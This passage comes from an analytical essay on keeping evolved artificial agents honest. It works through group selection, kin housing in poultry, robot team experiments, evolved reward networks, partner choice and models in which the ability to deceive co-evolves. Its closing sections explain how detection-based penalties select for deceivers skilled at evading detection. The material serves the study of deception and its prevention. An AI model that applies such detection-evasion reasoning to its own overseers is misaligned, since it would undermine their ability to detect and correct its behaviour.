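Hamilton's rule gives the same answer. On average, 64% of an honest agent's groupmates are honest, compared with 36% of a dishonest agent's. The difference, 0.29, is the relatedness r, so rb is 1.44, which exceeds the cost of 1. If every group has five honest agents, r is slightly negative (−0.11), because an honest agent has one fewer honest groupmate than a dishonest agent has. *Price's equation made clear* concludes that kin selection and group selection are two descriptions of one process, and that the long dispute between their supporters had little substance.

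A software designer can delete the within-group term, which is rarely possible in nature. If the search copies each group with its composition intact, 55% of the places go to the first group's descendants and 45% to the second's, and honesty rises to 53%. Gardner shows that groups will look designed to maximise their own fitness only when something, such as clonality or the repression of competition, more or less abolishes selection inside them. Copying whole groups removes that selection directly. However, it doesn't help if every group has five honest agents, because there is then no difference between groups to select on.

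### A group score for caged hens

Some evidence for group scoring comes from poultry. Hens that share a cage may peck one another to death, and selecting the best individual layers can make the problem worse. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes an experiment that began in 1982 with a line of White Leghorns. Muir housed the daughters of each cockerel together in one cage and kept or rejected each family as a whole. An unselected control line lived in single-bird cages.

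Annual mortality in the shared cages fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, close to the 9.1% among control hens that lived alone. Most of the improvement in survival had come by the third generation. Eggs per hen housed, which counts hens that died, rose from 91 to 237 a year. Average survival doubled from 169 to 348 days, while the rate of laying rose from 52 to 68 eggs per hundred hen-days, so most of the extra eggs came from hens staying alive. Muir suggested that this kind of breeding might make beak trimming unnecessary.

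Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013) report in *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups* that individual selection from the same base population made survival worse. Breeders saw a similar failure in Japanese quail. In the experiment described in *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime*, researchers selected one line only for each bird's genetic effect on its own weight. After 23 cycles the birds were no heavier, and deaths had risen by 0.32 per hatch. The researchers selected a second line for each bird's effects on its cagemates as well as on itself, and that line gained 0.52 grams per hatch.

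The hens in each family shared a father, so Muir's design combined group scoring with relatedness. The 2013 quail experiment shows how the two can work together. Muir and colleagues kept two lines in cages of sixteen, selected both for weight at 43 days, and ranked individual birds with the same statistical method. The only difference was that one line lived with half-siblings and the other with birds from different families. The kin-housed line gained 1.30 grams per hatch and the other 0.13. Mortality in the later hatches was 6.6% among kin and 8.5% among non-kin.

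*Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* explains why housing alone can have this effect. A bird's weight depends partly on how its cagemates treat it, and related cagemates tend to share the genes that affect how it treats others. Its weight therefore also reflects the harm those genes do.

Group scoring also need not be all or nothing. Let P be an animal's performance and g the weight on its companions:

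score of animal i = Pᵢ + g × (the sum of its groupmates' performances)

With g = 0 this is individual selection, and with g = 1 every member receives the group's total. The ranking method in the quail experiment gave cagemates an effective weight of about 0.23 in the kin groups and zero in the others, so the experiment can't separate the effects of relatedness and group scoring. Muir and colleagues calculated from the birds' estimated genetic parameters that full group selection (g = 1) would produce the fastest gains. Groups of half-siblings would come close to those gains at g = 0.2. Unrelated groups would get most of the benefit at 0.2 but would need about 0.8 to come equally close.

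A smaller g has an advantage over the long run. Keeping or rejecting whole families leaves few to breed, which increases inbreeding and loses useful variants by chance. A software search that copies a few winning groups would lose variety in the same way.

These birds injured each other openly and had no signals to lie with, so the experiments are evidence about harm rather than deception. The closest evidence on deception is still the arena experiments by Floreano and colleagues, in which colony selection produced useful signals even among unrelated robots.

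### Free riders

An agent that enjoys its companions' honest signals and sends none itself is a free rider. In the worked example, free riders did better than their honest groupmates, and they will keep spreading inside groups whenever individual success affects who is copied. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, models this conflict. Let z, between 0 and 1, be an agent's tendency to compete with its groupmates, and let y be the average in its group. The agent's fitness is

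w = (z/y) × (1 − y)

An agent takes a larger share of its group's output by competing harder, but competition reduces that output. The tendency to compete, z, settles at 1 − r, where r is the share of the trait's variation that lies between groups. In groups of clones, all the variation lies between groups, so the agents stop competing. When a program fills groups of ten at random, a tenth of the variation lies between groups, and z settles at 0.9.

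Two ordinary design choices can make matters worse. A program may give every group nearly the same number of places in the next generation, whatever its score. If competition lowers a group's output by only a fraction ε of what it did before, Frank's solution becomes

z = (1 − r)/(1 − r(1 − ε))

At r = 0.5, reducing ε from 1 to 0.1 raises z from 0.5 to 0.91. The other mistake is to let agents breed inside their groups for many rounds before comparing the groups. Frank (2024), in *Natural selection at multiple scales*, arrives at the same formula for this case, with ε replaced by the frequency of competition between groups relative to competition within them. Comparing groups once for every ten rounds of selection inside them also gives z = 0.91. *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models* (2026) finds that whether cooperation survives in two-level models depends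 on how the modeller implements group splitting, extinction and similar events.

Copying whole groups stops free riders from becoming more common within their group, but it doesn't remove them. Two free riders in a group with eight honest members are copied along with the rest. They decline only if the search can compare their group with one that has nine or ten honest members.

The designer also has to choose how to combine the members' fitness into a group score. In *Cooperation guides evolution in a minimal model of biological evolution* (2025), scoring each group by its fittest member led to a median fitness of 149, compared with 48.5 when the score was the sum of the members' fitness. The proposed explanation is that weaker agents survived because stronger groupmates protected them, which kept the population more varied. Among foragers that can lie, scoring by the fittest member would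 be dangerous, because a group in which one liar ate well and nine victims starved would beat a group in which all ten ate moderately.

### When a good agent has a bad team

A group's total score gives little information about which members earned it. This is called the credit assignment problem. In *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation*, Waibel, Keller and Floreano (2009) measured its effect on performance in simulated teams of ten small robots that pushed tokens to a white wall. One robot could move a small token, but moving a large token took at least two robots.

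The researchers used the same four combinations of team and selection as in the signalling experiments. Each population had 100 teams. A robot's or team's chance of becoming a parent was proportional to its score. When the program selected a team of strangers, it picked one of the ten members at random as the parent. The researchers ran each combination 20 times on each of three tasks, and each run lasted 300 generations.

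- **Individual foraging.** The arena held six small tokens, each worth one point to the robot that delivered it.
- **Cooperative foraging.** It held four large tokens, each worth one point to every member of the team, whether or not it had helped.
- **Altruistic foraging.** It held six small and four large tokens under the same rules, so a robot that helped with a large token earned no more from it than its idle teammates and lost time for collecting small ones.

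| Team members | What the program selected | Individual foraging | Cooperative foraging | Altruistic foraging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | Robots | Middling | High | High |
| Clones | Teams | Middling | High | High |
| Strangers | Robots | Best | Lower | Lower, with mostly small tokens collected |
| Strangers | Teams | Worst | Lower | Lower, with mostly large tokens collected |

Selecting whole teams of unrelated robots gave the worst results at individual foraging because a good robot could be on a bad team, or a bad robot on a good one. If the ten members' skills vary independently and equally, each member accounts for a tenth of the variance in the team's total, so the correlation between a robot's own skill and its team's score is only about 0.32. Individual selection scores each robot directly on its own tokens. Cooperation brought no gain in this task, so team scoring weakened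 selection for foraging skill without any benefit in return.

Clonal teams did worse because, as in the signalling experiments, they tested only a tenth as many genomes as teams of strangers. Each genome had ten times as many trials, but the more accurate scores evidently helped less than testing more genomes. When Waibel and colleagues gave both kinds of team the same number of genomes and trials per genome, clones did as well as individually selected strangers, and strangers under team selection still did worst.

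In cooperative foraging, clones scored up to 70% higher than strangers. Selecting individual strangers was no better than selecting teams, since everyone in a team received the same points. The researchers then gave five points to each of the two robots that carried a large token and nothing to the others. With equal numbers of genomes, individual selection of strangers then scored higher than team selection, but still lower than the clones. Waibel and colleagues suggest that clones did better because a clone has to coordinate with only one type of partner, while a stranger has to learn to coordinate with nine different partners who change every generation.

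The altruistic task is the most informative about motives. Among strangers, individual and team selection produced similar total scores, but robots selected individually collected mostly small tokens, while those selected as teams collected mostly large ones. Team selection removed the advantage of neglecting the group, even though it was poor at finding skilful robots.

In a follow-up experiment, researchers selected unrelated robots individually and, for 300 generations, gave each robot points for the large tokens it carried. The robots collected a higher proportion of the large tokens than of the small ones. The researchers then shared those points among the whole team. By generation 500, the robots were collecting mostly small tokens, and the team's total had fallen. A shared bonus does not produce cooperation if the program still ranks team members against one another, because it adds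 the same amount to every member's score.

Waibel and colleagues recommend using many clonal teams, to preserve variety, when a designer can't tell how much cooperation a task will need. They advise against selecting unrelated agents as teams for tasks without specialised roles. They did not test tasks that reward specialisation, or teams that mix clones with unrelated agents.

### Using the group's score only to choose drives

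Credit assignment is even harder for agents that learn, because an agent can't tell from a total at the end of its lifetime which of its many moves helped. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes et al., 2019) addressed this by using the group's score only to select drives, while the agents learned their behaviour from moment-to-moment rewards.

The experiments used two games for five players on a grid. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean a polluted aquifer, which earns them nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples remain nearby, and if the agents strip a patch bare, it never recovers. In both games, an agent can "tag" another, in which case the tagger loses 1 point and the victim loses 50.

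Each agent has two neural networks. The policy network chooses its moves, and the much smaller reward network supplies its inherited drive. The agent learns from

total reward = its own game points + u(f), where u(f) = vᵀσ(Wᵀf + b)

Here f is a list of five numbers, one for each player, that track the points each player has recently received. At every step, the program multiplies the old number by 0.975 and adds the new points, so a point counts for half as much after about 27 steps. The function σ turns negative values into zero. The weights W, b and v, fourteen numbers in all, make up the evolving drive. Depending on these weights, the network can make another agent's success rewarding, unrewarding or punishing.

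Learning is faster than evolution in this setup. The population contains 50 policies, and in each 1,000-step episode five of them play together and learn from their total rewards. The program begins to copy successful networks and alter their evolving settings only after four million steps. Unlike the newborn foragers described earlier, the copies also inherit what the policy network has learned.

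Wang and colleagues compared two ways of assigning drives. In the first, each agent has its own reward network, and selection depends on that agent's game points. In the second, all five players in an episode share one reward network, drawn from a separate population. The program still selects policies by individual points, but it selects reward networks by the whole group's points.

They also varied whether agents were matched at random or grouped with others of similar cooperativeness (assortative matching). In Cleanup, the program measured cooperativeness by how many steps an agent had spent cleaning. In Harvest, it used how far the agent's points fell below the average.

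| Reward network | Matching | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | Fell to zero | About 400 points, as when everyone grabs apples as fast as possible |
| None | Assortative | No better | No better |
| Individual | Random | No better | Moderately better |
| Individual | Assortative | Very high | Very high |
| Shared | Random | Very high | Very high |

When agents were matched at random, their individual drives evolved to be selfish, as theory predicts for unrelated rivals. Assortative matching worked only when agents also had drives that responded to other players. It requires information about how cooperative each agent is, but the shared network achieved the same result without that information. The shared network also performed as well as an aversion to inequality that other researchers had designed by hand.

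Because the five players share a drive, they are clones with respect to that drive, even if their policies differ. The experiment therefore supports group scoring combined with shared drives. Wang and colleagues did not test group scoring on groups whose members had different reward networks, which is where Waibel and colleagues found selection so inefficient.

The evolved drives differed between the games. In Cleanup, agents only needed to find other players' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, the network developed two large weights of opposite sign, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a more complicated preference that also guards against others taking too many apples. A designer who had written one prosocial reward for both games might have missed this difference.

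In Harvest, agents with individual reward networks tagged each other more than agents with the shared network did. Tagging immediately hurts both sides, but it may be a punishment that benefits the tagger later, so the individual drives may not have been spiteful. Tagging was also frequent in a version where the network used the points agents expected to earn instead of those they had received. That version was less stable and generally did worse, probably because the agents first had to learn accurate expectations.

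None of these agents could deceive another about its rewards, because the program gave every reward network the true figures. An agent that could fake or hide its success might easily exploit a drive that responds to the apparent success of others. Wang and colleagues left noisy signals and deception to future work.

### Luck in the group's score

A group may also win because food happened to appear nearby. The usual remedy is to average its score over repeated trials. *Role Differentiation in a Coupled Resource Ecology under Multi-Level Selection* averages each group's fitness over several random starting conditions, and Waibel and colleagues averaged ten three-minute trials per team. Wang and colleagues kept a running average that gave each new episode a weight of 0.1%.

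Repeating a trial with the same team averages out luck from the board, but the program also has to keep changing the teams to average out luck in teammates. Wang and colleagues did this by pairing each shared reward network with many different policies, so a network could not succeed for long just because it was paired with skilful players. Even then, a high average score does not prove that members helped one another. *Beyond formal equivalence* argues that the between-group term in the Price equation can be positive simply because some groups contain fitter individuals, so the calculation alone cannot establish the level at which selection acts.

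Repeating trials also takes computing time that the search could use to test new genomes, and detecting lies that harm the group only slightly may take many trials. If a member's lies lower the group's total score by 1 unit and that score has a standard deviation of about 10 units across trials, the average of 100 trials still has a standard error of about 1, as large as the effect.

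## Letting agents choose and inspect their partners

Clonal groups and group scores both reduce lying by making the victim's loss count against the liar's genome. Partner choice relies instead on the liar's need for someone to lie to. If honest agents can refuse or abandon liars, honesty may improve an agent's own score, even when the agents are unrelated rivals and the search scores them one by one.

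Suppose that two foragers can make a joint trip on which each follows the other's light. The food each one gets depends on whether they signal honestly:

| | Partner is honest | Partner lies |
|---|---|---|
| Honest agent gets | 3 | 1 |
| Liar gets | 4 | 2 |

An agent gets one unit more by lying, whatever its partner does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. If the program pairs agents at random for single trips, liars take over and everyone ends up with 2 units instead of 3.

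### Leaving a dishonest partner

Suppose pairs make many trips together, and either agent can leave after any trip but loses 0.5 units by doing so. An honest agent gets 1 unit per trip with a liar and would get 3 with an honest partner. If a share h of the available partners are honest and T trips remain, leaving a liar brings an expected gain of 2hT, so it is worthwhile when 2hT is more than 0.5. If half of the available partners are honest, leaving is worthwhile even with one trip left, but if only one in a hundred is honest, more than 25 trips must remain. Lab News' *Want to keep your partner?* gives the same two conditions for animals: there must be better partners available and enough time left to benefit from one.

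A liar has to keep searching for partners if honest ones keep leaving it. If half of the available partners are honest, the liar averages 3 units per trip but loses 0.5 units each time it changes partners. An honest agent meets one liar on average before it finds an honest partner, and loses 2.5 units to missed food and searching. After that it earns 3 units on every trip. The honest agent therefore earns more overall if agents live for more than about six trips.

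Getting honesty started is much harder. If one available partner in a hundred is honest, an honest agent must live for more than 200 trips to do better than liars that stay together and earn 2 units each per trip. McNamara, Barta and colleagues (2008), in *The coevolution of choosiness and cooperation*, simulated a population that can avoid this barrier because its agents differ by degrees.

*Coevolution of choosiness and cooperation* (Bownds, 2008) models agents that each inherit two traits. Cooperativeness, x, is the effort an agent puts into helping its partner, and choosiness, y, is the lowest cooperativeness it will accept from a partner. Agents do not adjust either trait in response to the partner they meet. In each round, a pair plays a game whose payoffs depend on both partners' efforts, and an agent does best if its partner puts in most of the effort. Either agent can then leave,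 in which case the program pairs both with new partners at random.

Cooperation can grow in small steps from an uncooperative start. If some agents are slightly more helpful than others, a slightly choosy agent gains by leaving the least helpful ones. Once some agents are choosy, a slightly more helpful agent gains because its partners stay. Being even choosier then becomes worthwhile because there are better partners to find. McNamara and colleagues call the resulting competition to be more generous than others "competitive altruism". According to Yam's *Choosiness for Cooperation*, choosiness and helpfulness rise together when agents play many rounds, which corresponds to a long lifespan, because agents whose partners repeatedly leave them lose more from having to search for new ones.

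The feedback also depends on continuing variation in how cooperative agents are. If every agent were equally cooperative, a choosy agent would gain nothing by searching, and selection would stop maintaining choosiness. Less helpful mutants could then spread among partners that no longer leave. Mutation therefore helps to preserve choosiness by continuing to produce bad partners, whereas in clonal groups it undermines cooperation by continuing to produce cheats.

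This suggests that designers should give agents long lives, keep some variety in the population, and let agents leave their partners with a small penalty. Without any penalty, a liar could easily find a new victim, so being abandoned would hardly hurt it, especially when most of the available agents are honest.

The model has two gaps in how it treats deception. First, its agents behave consistently, so none of them can behave well for twenty rounds and then cheat when the stakes are high. Second, an agent learns about a partner by playing with it, so every liar can deceive each new partner at least once. A victim that has already left gains nothing by warning others. A designer could publish every agent's past conduct, which would warn others without any effort from the victim, but selection would then favor agents whose records looked good.

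### A conscience that others can see

Agents can avoid even the first loss if they can recognise an honest partner in advance. Robert Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, gives the example of blushing, which may reveal a lie, but being known as someone who blushes can be a great advantage where people need to trust one another. (Robert Frank is not the Frank whose models of competition between groups appear above.) Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank’s Passions Within Reason*, summarises the wider theory that guilt can stop people from cheating even when a cool calculation favours it.

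In Frank's theory, a conscience is an inherited drive that makes cheating unpleasant, so its owner stays honest even in a single encounter where nobody could punish a lie. The owner loses food by passing up chances to cheat, so the drive can survive only if others can see it and respond. Saying "I have a conscience" doesn't show that someone has one, because a liar can say it too. The theory relies instead on signs that tend to accompany the emotion, such as facial expression and tone of voice.

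鵜野 (2021), in *道徳的情操は経済的選好の限界を越えられるか* (roughly, "Can moral sentiments go beyond the limits of economic preferences?"), works through the mathematics. Each agent inherits either honesty or dishonesty and shows a visible sign S, which is the average for its type (3 for honest agents, 2 for dishonest ones) plus random noise. In this version the noise never exceeds 2 in either direction, so honest agents show signs between 1 and 5 and dishonest agents between 0 and 4. A sign above 4 proves honesty and a sign below 1 proves dishonesty, but anything in between is ambiguous.

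An agent can choose between a full venture, which requires trust and has the payoffs in the table above, and a limited venture, in which cheating is impossible and each partner gets 2. If h is the honest share of the population, the probability that an agent showing the sign S is honest is

P = h · f_H(S) / [h · f_H(S) + (1 − h) · f_D(S)]

where f_H and f_D give how common the sign is among honest and dishonest agents. An honest agent expects 3P + (1 − P) from the full venture, so it accepts only if P is at least one half. When half of the population is honest, it accepts partners with signs above 2.5. When 30% are honest, it requires a sign of about 3.2. Everyone wants a partner with a high sign, so the two agents with the highest signs pair up, then the next two, and so on.

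Honest agents can invade a dishonest population. When they are very rare, they trust only partners with signs above 4. About 14% of honest agents show such a sign, and these find one another and earn 3. The remaining honest agents take the limited venture and earn 2, so honest agents average about 2.14, compared with 2 for dishonest agents.

Dishonest agents can invade an honest population just as easily. When nearly everyone is honest, agents trust any partner with a sign above 1. About 86% of dishonest agents pass, and each earns 4 from an honest partner. Dishonest agents average about 3.7 overall, compared with 3 for honest agents.

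Each type gains when it is rare, so selection leads to a mixture. With these numbers, the two types earn the same when slightly more than half of the population is honest. The average payoff is then about 2.3, compared with 2 if agents never trusted each other and 3 if all were honest. Even a free and fairly informative sign therefore recovers only about 30% of the payoff lost to dishonesty.

The result depends on the gap between the two averages. If the sign were perfectly reliable, honest agents would pair only with one another and drive out the dishonest ones. If dishonest agents could copy the sign perfectly, it would carry no information. The model fixes the quality of mimicry in advance, so it cannot show whether the gap would survive further evolution. 鵜野 gives the example of the monarch butterfly, which stores poison and has a wing pattern that warns predators. The viceroy has a similar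 pattern but no poison, and the two have long coexisted.

*Emotions as strategic signals* (2004) raises a deeper objection, arguing that emotions can serve as commitment devices in assurance games but not in prisoner's dilemmas. In an assurance game, an agent does best by cooperating if its partner cooperates, so an emotion only has to convince each side that the other will. In a prisoner's dilemma, an agent would do better by showing the emotion and then cheating. Frank's model avoids this problem by assuming that the inherited conscience produces both the sign and the honest behaviour. A designer would have to build that connection into the agents or stop selection from breaking it.

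### Why inspection leaves some liars

Checking a partner usually takes time or computing power. David Friedman points out in *The Rational Bully* that if everyone were honest, employers would have no reason to put effort into distinguishing honest workers from pretenders, and a moderately good liar could prosper.

Suppose that an inspection costs 0.25 units and always reveals whether the partner is honest. An honest agent has three choices:

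- Trusting without inspection gives 3h + (1 − h), or 1 + 2h.
- Inspecting, and taking the limited venture with any liar it finds, gives 3h + 2(1 − h) − 0.25, or 1.75 + h.
- Always taking the limited venture gives 2.

Inspection is the best choice when between 25% and 75% of the population is honest. In that range, honest agents always catch liars and earn more than 2, while liars earn exactly 2, so honesty spreads. Above 75%, inspecting lowers an agent's payoff, so agents stop checking and liars spread.

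The population settles at 75% honest, with honest agents inspecting two thirds of their partners. In a quarter of its encounters, a liar meets an honest agent that doesn't inspect it, and earns 4. It earns 2 in the rest, so it averages 2.5. Honest agents also average 2.5, whether they inspect or not. With these payoffs, the share of liars equals the payoff an agent gives up to inspect, as long as that is below half a unit. Reducing this amount from 0.25 to 0.1 reduces the share of liars from 25% to 10%, but only reducing it to zero would remove them.

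The mixture is stable if agents learn within their lifetimes (the inner loop) how often to inspect, because they then respond to a rise in lying long before later generations would. If the habit of inspecting is inherited and evolves only as fast as honesty, the population in this example swings more and more widely between trust and suspicion, and liars can eventually take over.

Honesty is also harder to establish when agents lose payoff by inspecting partners. When fewer than 25% of agents are honest, inspection isn't worthwhile, so honest agents take the limited venture and earn the same 2 units as liars. Selection then doesn't favour them, unlike in Frank's model, where agents can observe the sign without this loss. A designer could compensate agents for inspecting at the beginning of a run, when honest agents are rare.

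A designer may also want to know how many liars remain. *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (2013) gives the example of an observer who may know how many young people have been caught using fake identity cards to buy alcohol in shops, but not how many own one. A formal model can relate the two numbers. In the foraging example, honest agents catch a liar in exactly half of its encounters at equilibrium, however much fitness they lose by inspecting. If they catch 10 liars per round in a population of 100, about 20 of the agents are liars. The calculation would fail if some liars could pass inspection.

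### What changes when drives are visible

Frank's model allows only two types of agent. Economists who study the evolution of preferences usually let many drives compete, using the indirect evolutionary approach. Like the outer loop, this approach separates drive from fitness.

If drives are hidden and the program pairs agents at random, a drive affects its owner's fitness only through the owner's own behaviour, because other agents cannot respond to it. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent with an aversion to lying loses a unit on every trip and gains nothing in return, so selection removes the aversion.

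Visible drives change this, because a mutant can recognise others of its type. Suppose everyone lies, and a few mutants appear that prefer to be honest with each other and lie to everyone else. They earn as much as the others when they meet liars and more when they meet each other, so they spread. Arthur Robson described a version of this argument, known as the "secret handshake", in 1990. Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya extended it in 2007 to a population in which any preference can arise. *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) reports the 2007 finding that only efficient outcomes can be stable when agents observe each other's preferences with sufficiently high probability. An outcome is efficient here if it gives the two agents the highest possible combined fitness.

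How agents obtain the information also matters. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya found that a signal that fully reveals the opponent's preferences can make a strict Nash equilibrium unstable, even if the signal appears very rarely. In a strict Nash equilibrium, any agent that changes its behaviour alone does worse. Pardo (2017), in *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”*, shows that every strict Nash equilibrium is stable if the signal is almost uninformative, however often agents receive it.

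The secret handshake helps explain this difference. Mutants that occasionally recognise each other with certainty can cooperate when they do and otherwise behave like everyone else, whereas mutants with only a faint clue would often cooperate with the wrong partner. A designer who wants to move a population out of a bad convention may therefore do better with rare but reliable inspections than with constant weak hints.

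### When the ability to deceive evolves too

When agents benefit from appearing honest, selection favors those that fake their drives. Heller and Mohlin therefore let preferences evolve together with the ability to deceive others about those preferences.

Each agent in their model inherits a preference and a cognitive level n, where the lowest level is 1. Level n reduces fitness by kₙ, which rises with n from k₁ = 0. An agent can deceive only opponents of a lower level. Let dₙ be the probability that an agent of level n deceives one of level 1. When deception succeeds, the deceiver sees its victim's preferences and can make the victim believe anything about what the deceiver will do. When it fails, or when both agents have the same level, each sees the other's preferences and they play a Nash equilibrium of the game defined by those preferences. Agents meet in random pairs drawn from an infinite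 population.

Two quantities determine whether an efficient outcome can last. The deviation gain, G, is the most an agent can gain by changing its action while its partner keeps to the efficient one. The effective cost of deception, C, is the smallest ratio of cost to success across all the higher levels:

C = minimum of kₙ/dₙ, for n ≥ 2

Heller and Mohlin prove that an efficient outcome is stable if and only if

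G ≤ C

The proof covers generic games, in which different outcomes give different payoffs and different totals. It also requires a symmetric efficient outcome, in which both agents take the same action. Finally, it requires a "punishment action" that keeps an opponent below the efficient payoff whatever the opponent does. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is such an action.

On the foragers' joint trip, a liar gets 4 from an honest partner instead of 3, so G = 1. Suppose that higher levels have these costs and chances of success:

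| Cognitive level | Cost in fitness | Chance of deceiving a level-1 agent | Cost divided by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 2.0 |

The smallest ratio is 1.4, which is more than 1, so honest cooperation is stable. A level-3 mutant would gain 1 unit in half of its encounters and lose 0.7 by having the ability, a net loss of 0.2. If a new trick let level-3 agents deceive 80% of the time with the same 0.7 loss, the ratio would fall to about 0.88. The mutant would then have a net gain of 0.1 and could invade.

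In the stable population, every agent has the lowest cognitive level, because a clever agent has nothing to exploit where everyone cooperates. Deception disappears even though it remains possible. Heller and Mohlin support this outcome with a conditional drive. An agent with this drive is willing to cooperate with a partner that cooperates but prefers to punish one that does anything else, so it does not value honesty for its own sake.

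When G is greater than C, no population is stable in these games. Heller and Mohlin conjecture that the population would cycle endlessly between periods when almost everyone is naive and cooperative and periods when agents of several cognitive levels coexist and play inefficiently. They leave analyzing these dynamics to future research.

The result depends heavily on whether agents always see each other's type when neither deceives the other. Heller and Mohlin also studied a version in which they see it only with probability p. For any p below 1, cooperation in games like the prisoner's dilemma is no longer stable, however large the fitness penalty for deception. An outcome that is both efficient and a Nash equilibrium can be stable at any p. This fits the point in *Emotions as strategic signals* that honesty is much easier to maintain when an agent has no reason to lie to an honest partner.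 A designer may therefore achieve more by changing the payoffs than by improving agents' ability to read one another.

Imperfect inspection can still be useful. Frank's honest agents survive with noisy signs because they can take a safe option and because agents with high signs pair up, whereas Heller and Mohlin's agents must play whomever they meet. But Frank's population also contains many liars at equilibrium, so imperfect visibility doesn't produce a stable, fully honest population in either model.

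### Agents that can read each other's code

Software agents could in principle show one another their source code, which would make them far more transparent than any animal. Suppose a program playing the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies of it cooperate and earn 3 each. If one player submits a different program, the other player's copy defects, and the player who switched earns at most 2. Neither player can gain by changing programs, so cooperation is stable even in a single encounter between selfish players. Moshe Tennenholtz named this a program equilibrium in 2004.

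This program is fragile, because one extra space in the opponent's code is enough to end cooperation. It also needs a guarantee that the displayed code is the code that runs. In an evolutionary search, the designer's program can provide that guarantee by reading each genome directly.

A learning agent's genome doesn't necessarily reveal what the agent will do, since an agent whose only drive is for food may have learned either to signal honestly or to lie. Its partner would also have to read what the agent has learned and predict what it would do in a situation new to both of them.

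Transparency can support bad outcomes as well as good ones. Heller and Mohlin considered drives that respond to the opponent's type as well as its actions, much as a program can respond to another program's code. If deception reduces fitness enough and the required cognitive level reduces it only a little, almost any outcome can be stable, including an inefficient one, because agents punish anyone of a different type. In the Hawk-Dove game, a standard model of conflict over a resource, they found that agents of different cognitive levels can coexist while cooperating only with their own type, with the higher levels exploiting the lower ones.

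### Does partner choice start an arms race?

An objection to all these schemes is that they reward an agent for convincing others that it is honest, whether or not it is. If one agent in a trusting population discovers a new way to deceive, nothing stops the trick from spreading until the others learn to detect it. Selection then favours a subtler trick. The designer could end up with agents that are highly skilled at deception and deeply suspicious of one another.

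The usual reply is that genuine goodwill is difficult to fake, so an agent may do better to have it than to fake it. Heller and Mohlin show that this reply holds if the fitness lost by investing in deception, divided by the chance that the deception succeeds, exceeds the fitness gained from a successful lie. The arms race then never starts, because the first mutant that invests in deception loses fitness. If the condition fails, the objection is correct, at least for the prisoner's dilemma and similar games. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner’s Dilemma Games* likewise notes that an arms race between reading minds and manipulating them could end in a standoff but need not, since either ability could gain an advantage.

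The problem is worse when agents compete only over shares of a fixed total. Heller and Mohlin analyse rock-paper-scissors, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. Suppose that a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, that level 2 lowers an agent's payoff by 1 but lets it always deceive level 1, and that level 3 lowers the payoff too much to be worthwhile. A population in which 90% of agents have level 2 can then be stable. A level-2 agent beats the 10% it can deceive and breaks even against its equals, so it earns 0.1 − 1 = −0.9. A level-1 agent loses to the 90% and also earns −0.9. If no agent had invested in deception, all would have earned zero.

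An evolutionary search can create this situation by accident if it copies only the top-ranked agents, even when food is plentiful. Earlier work had shown that spiteful behaviour can evolve in finite populations, and Heller and Mohlin assume an infinite one partly to set aside this related effect. Partner choice may therefore work poorly in a small pool of closely ranked rivals, where an honest partner's success can push an agent out of the group that gets copied.

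The cost of deception is the hardest part of the condition to guarantee for capable agents. In one of Heller and Mohlin's interpretations, kₙ is the performance an agent loses on other tasks by putting effort into learning to deceive. But an agent may become good at predicting others because this helps it to forage. Deception would then take little extra learning, and C could fall towards zero as agents improve. An agent that deceived itself would need even less effort to keep up the pretence.

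A designer can still influence the ratio. Limiting the gain from a successful lie reduces G. Letting agents inspect inherited drives through a channel that no agent can alter makes a fake less likely to go undetected, which raises C. If the agents control their own signs, the designer has to show that an honest sign still takes fewer resources to produce than a convincing copy, and has to check this again whenever the agents become more capable.

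## Penalising deception when it is caught

A designer can penalise deception with a program that looks for false signals and subtracts fitness from any agent it catches sending one. Partner choice protects a victim only if the victim has a better partner to go to, but a penalty can work even when the victim cannot leave the liar and never learns of the lie.

### How many lies the designer has to catch

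Let g be the fitness an agent gains from a lie that nobody detects, and let P be the fitness it loses if the program catches it. At a detection rate of q, a lie changes the agent's fitness on average by

(1 − q)g − qP

This is positive only when

q < g/(g + P)

If an undetected lie gains g = 1 and a caught lie loses P = 4, a deceiver benefits from lying on average only when the program catches fewer than 20% of lies. At a detection rate of 30%, the deceiver gains an average of 0.7 and loses 1.2 per lie, a net loss of 0.5. Selection then removes deceivers even though most of their lies succeed.

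The main advantage of penalties is that they work even with a detector this poor. The designer also doesn't have to assemble relatives, give up individual scores or know why an agent lied. A larger penalty can make up for a weaker detector, since raising P from 4 to 9 lowers the threshold from 20% to 10%. Once liars are rare, the program seldom has to apply the penalty.

The penalty has a limit, because no agent can leave fewer than zero copies. The harshest penalty is to give a caught liar a fitness of zero. If an honest agent's total fitness is 10, that makes P equal to 10 and the threshold about 9%. The limit hardly matters when a lie gains little, since at a gain of 0.1 the program needs to catch only about one lie in a hundred.

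### Larger penalties and better hiding

Suppose that a mutation makes a deceiver harder to detect, so that the program catches 15% of its lies instead of 30%. On average, the mutant then gains 0.85 and loses 0.6 per lie, a net gain of 0.25, so it can spread through an honest population.

A lie that escapes detection brings g and also avoids P, so each unit cut in q is worth g + P to a deceiver. Here the cut of 0.15 is worth 0.15 × 5 = 0.75. With P = 9, the same cut would be worth 0.15 × 10 = 1.5. In *Detection Avoidance*, Sanchirico (2006) complains that theories of law enforcement largely ignore offenders' efforts to avoid detection, although these are half of the problem in practice.

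| Detection rate | Average result of a lie when P = 4 | Average result of a lie when P = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.5 | −2.0 |
| 15% | +0.25 | −0.5 |
| 5% | +0.75 | +0.5 |

The larger penalty makes every deceiver in the table worse off, so it never makes lying more attractive compared with honesty. But it widens the gap between clumsy and skilful deceivers. If some deceivers can get below the new 10% threshold, they are the deceivers that survive.

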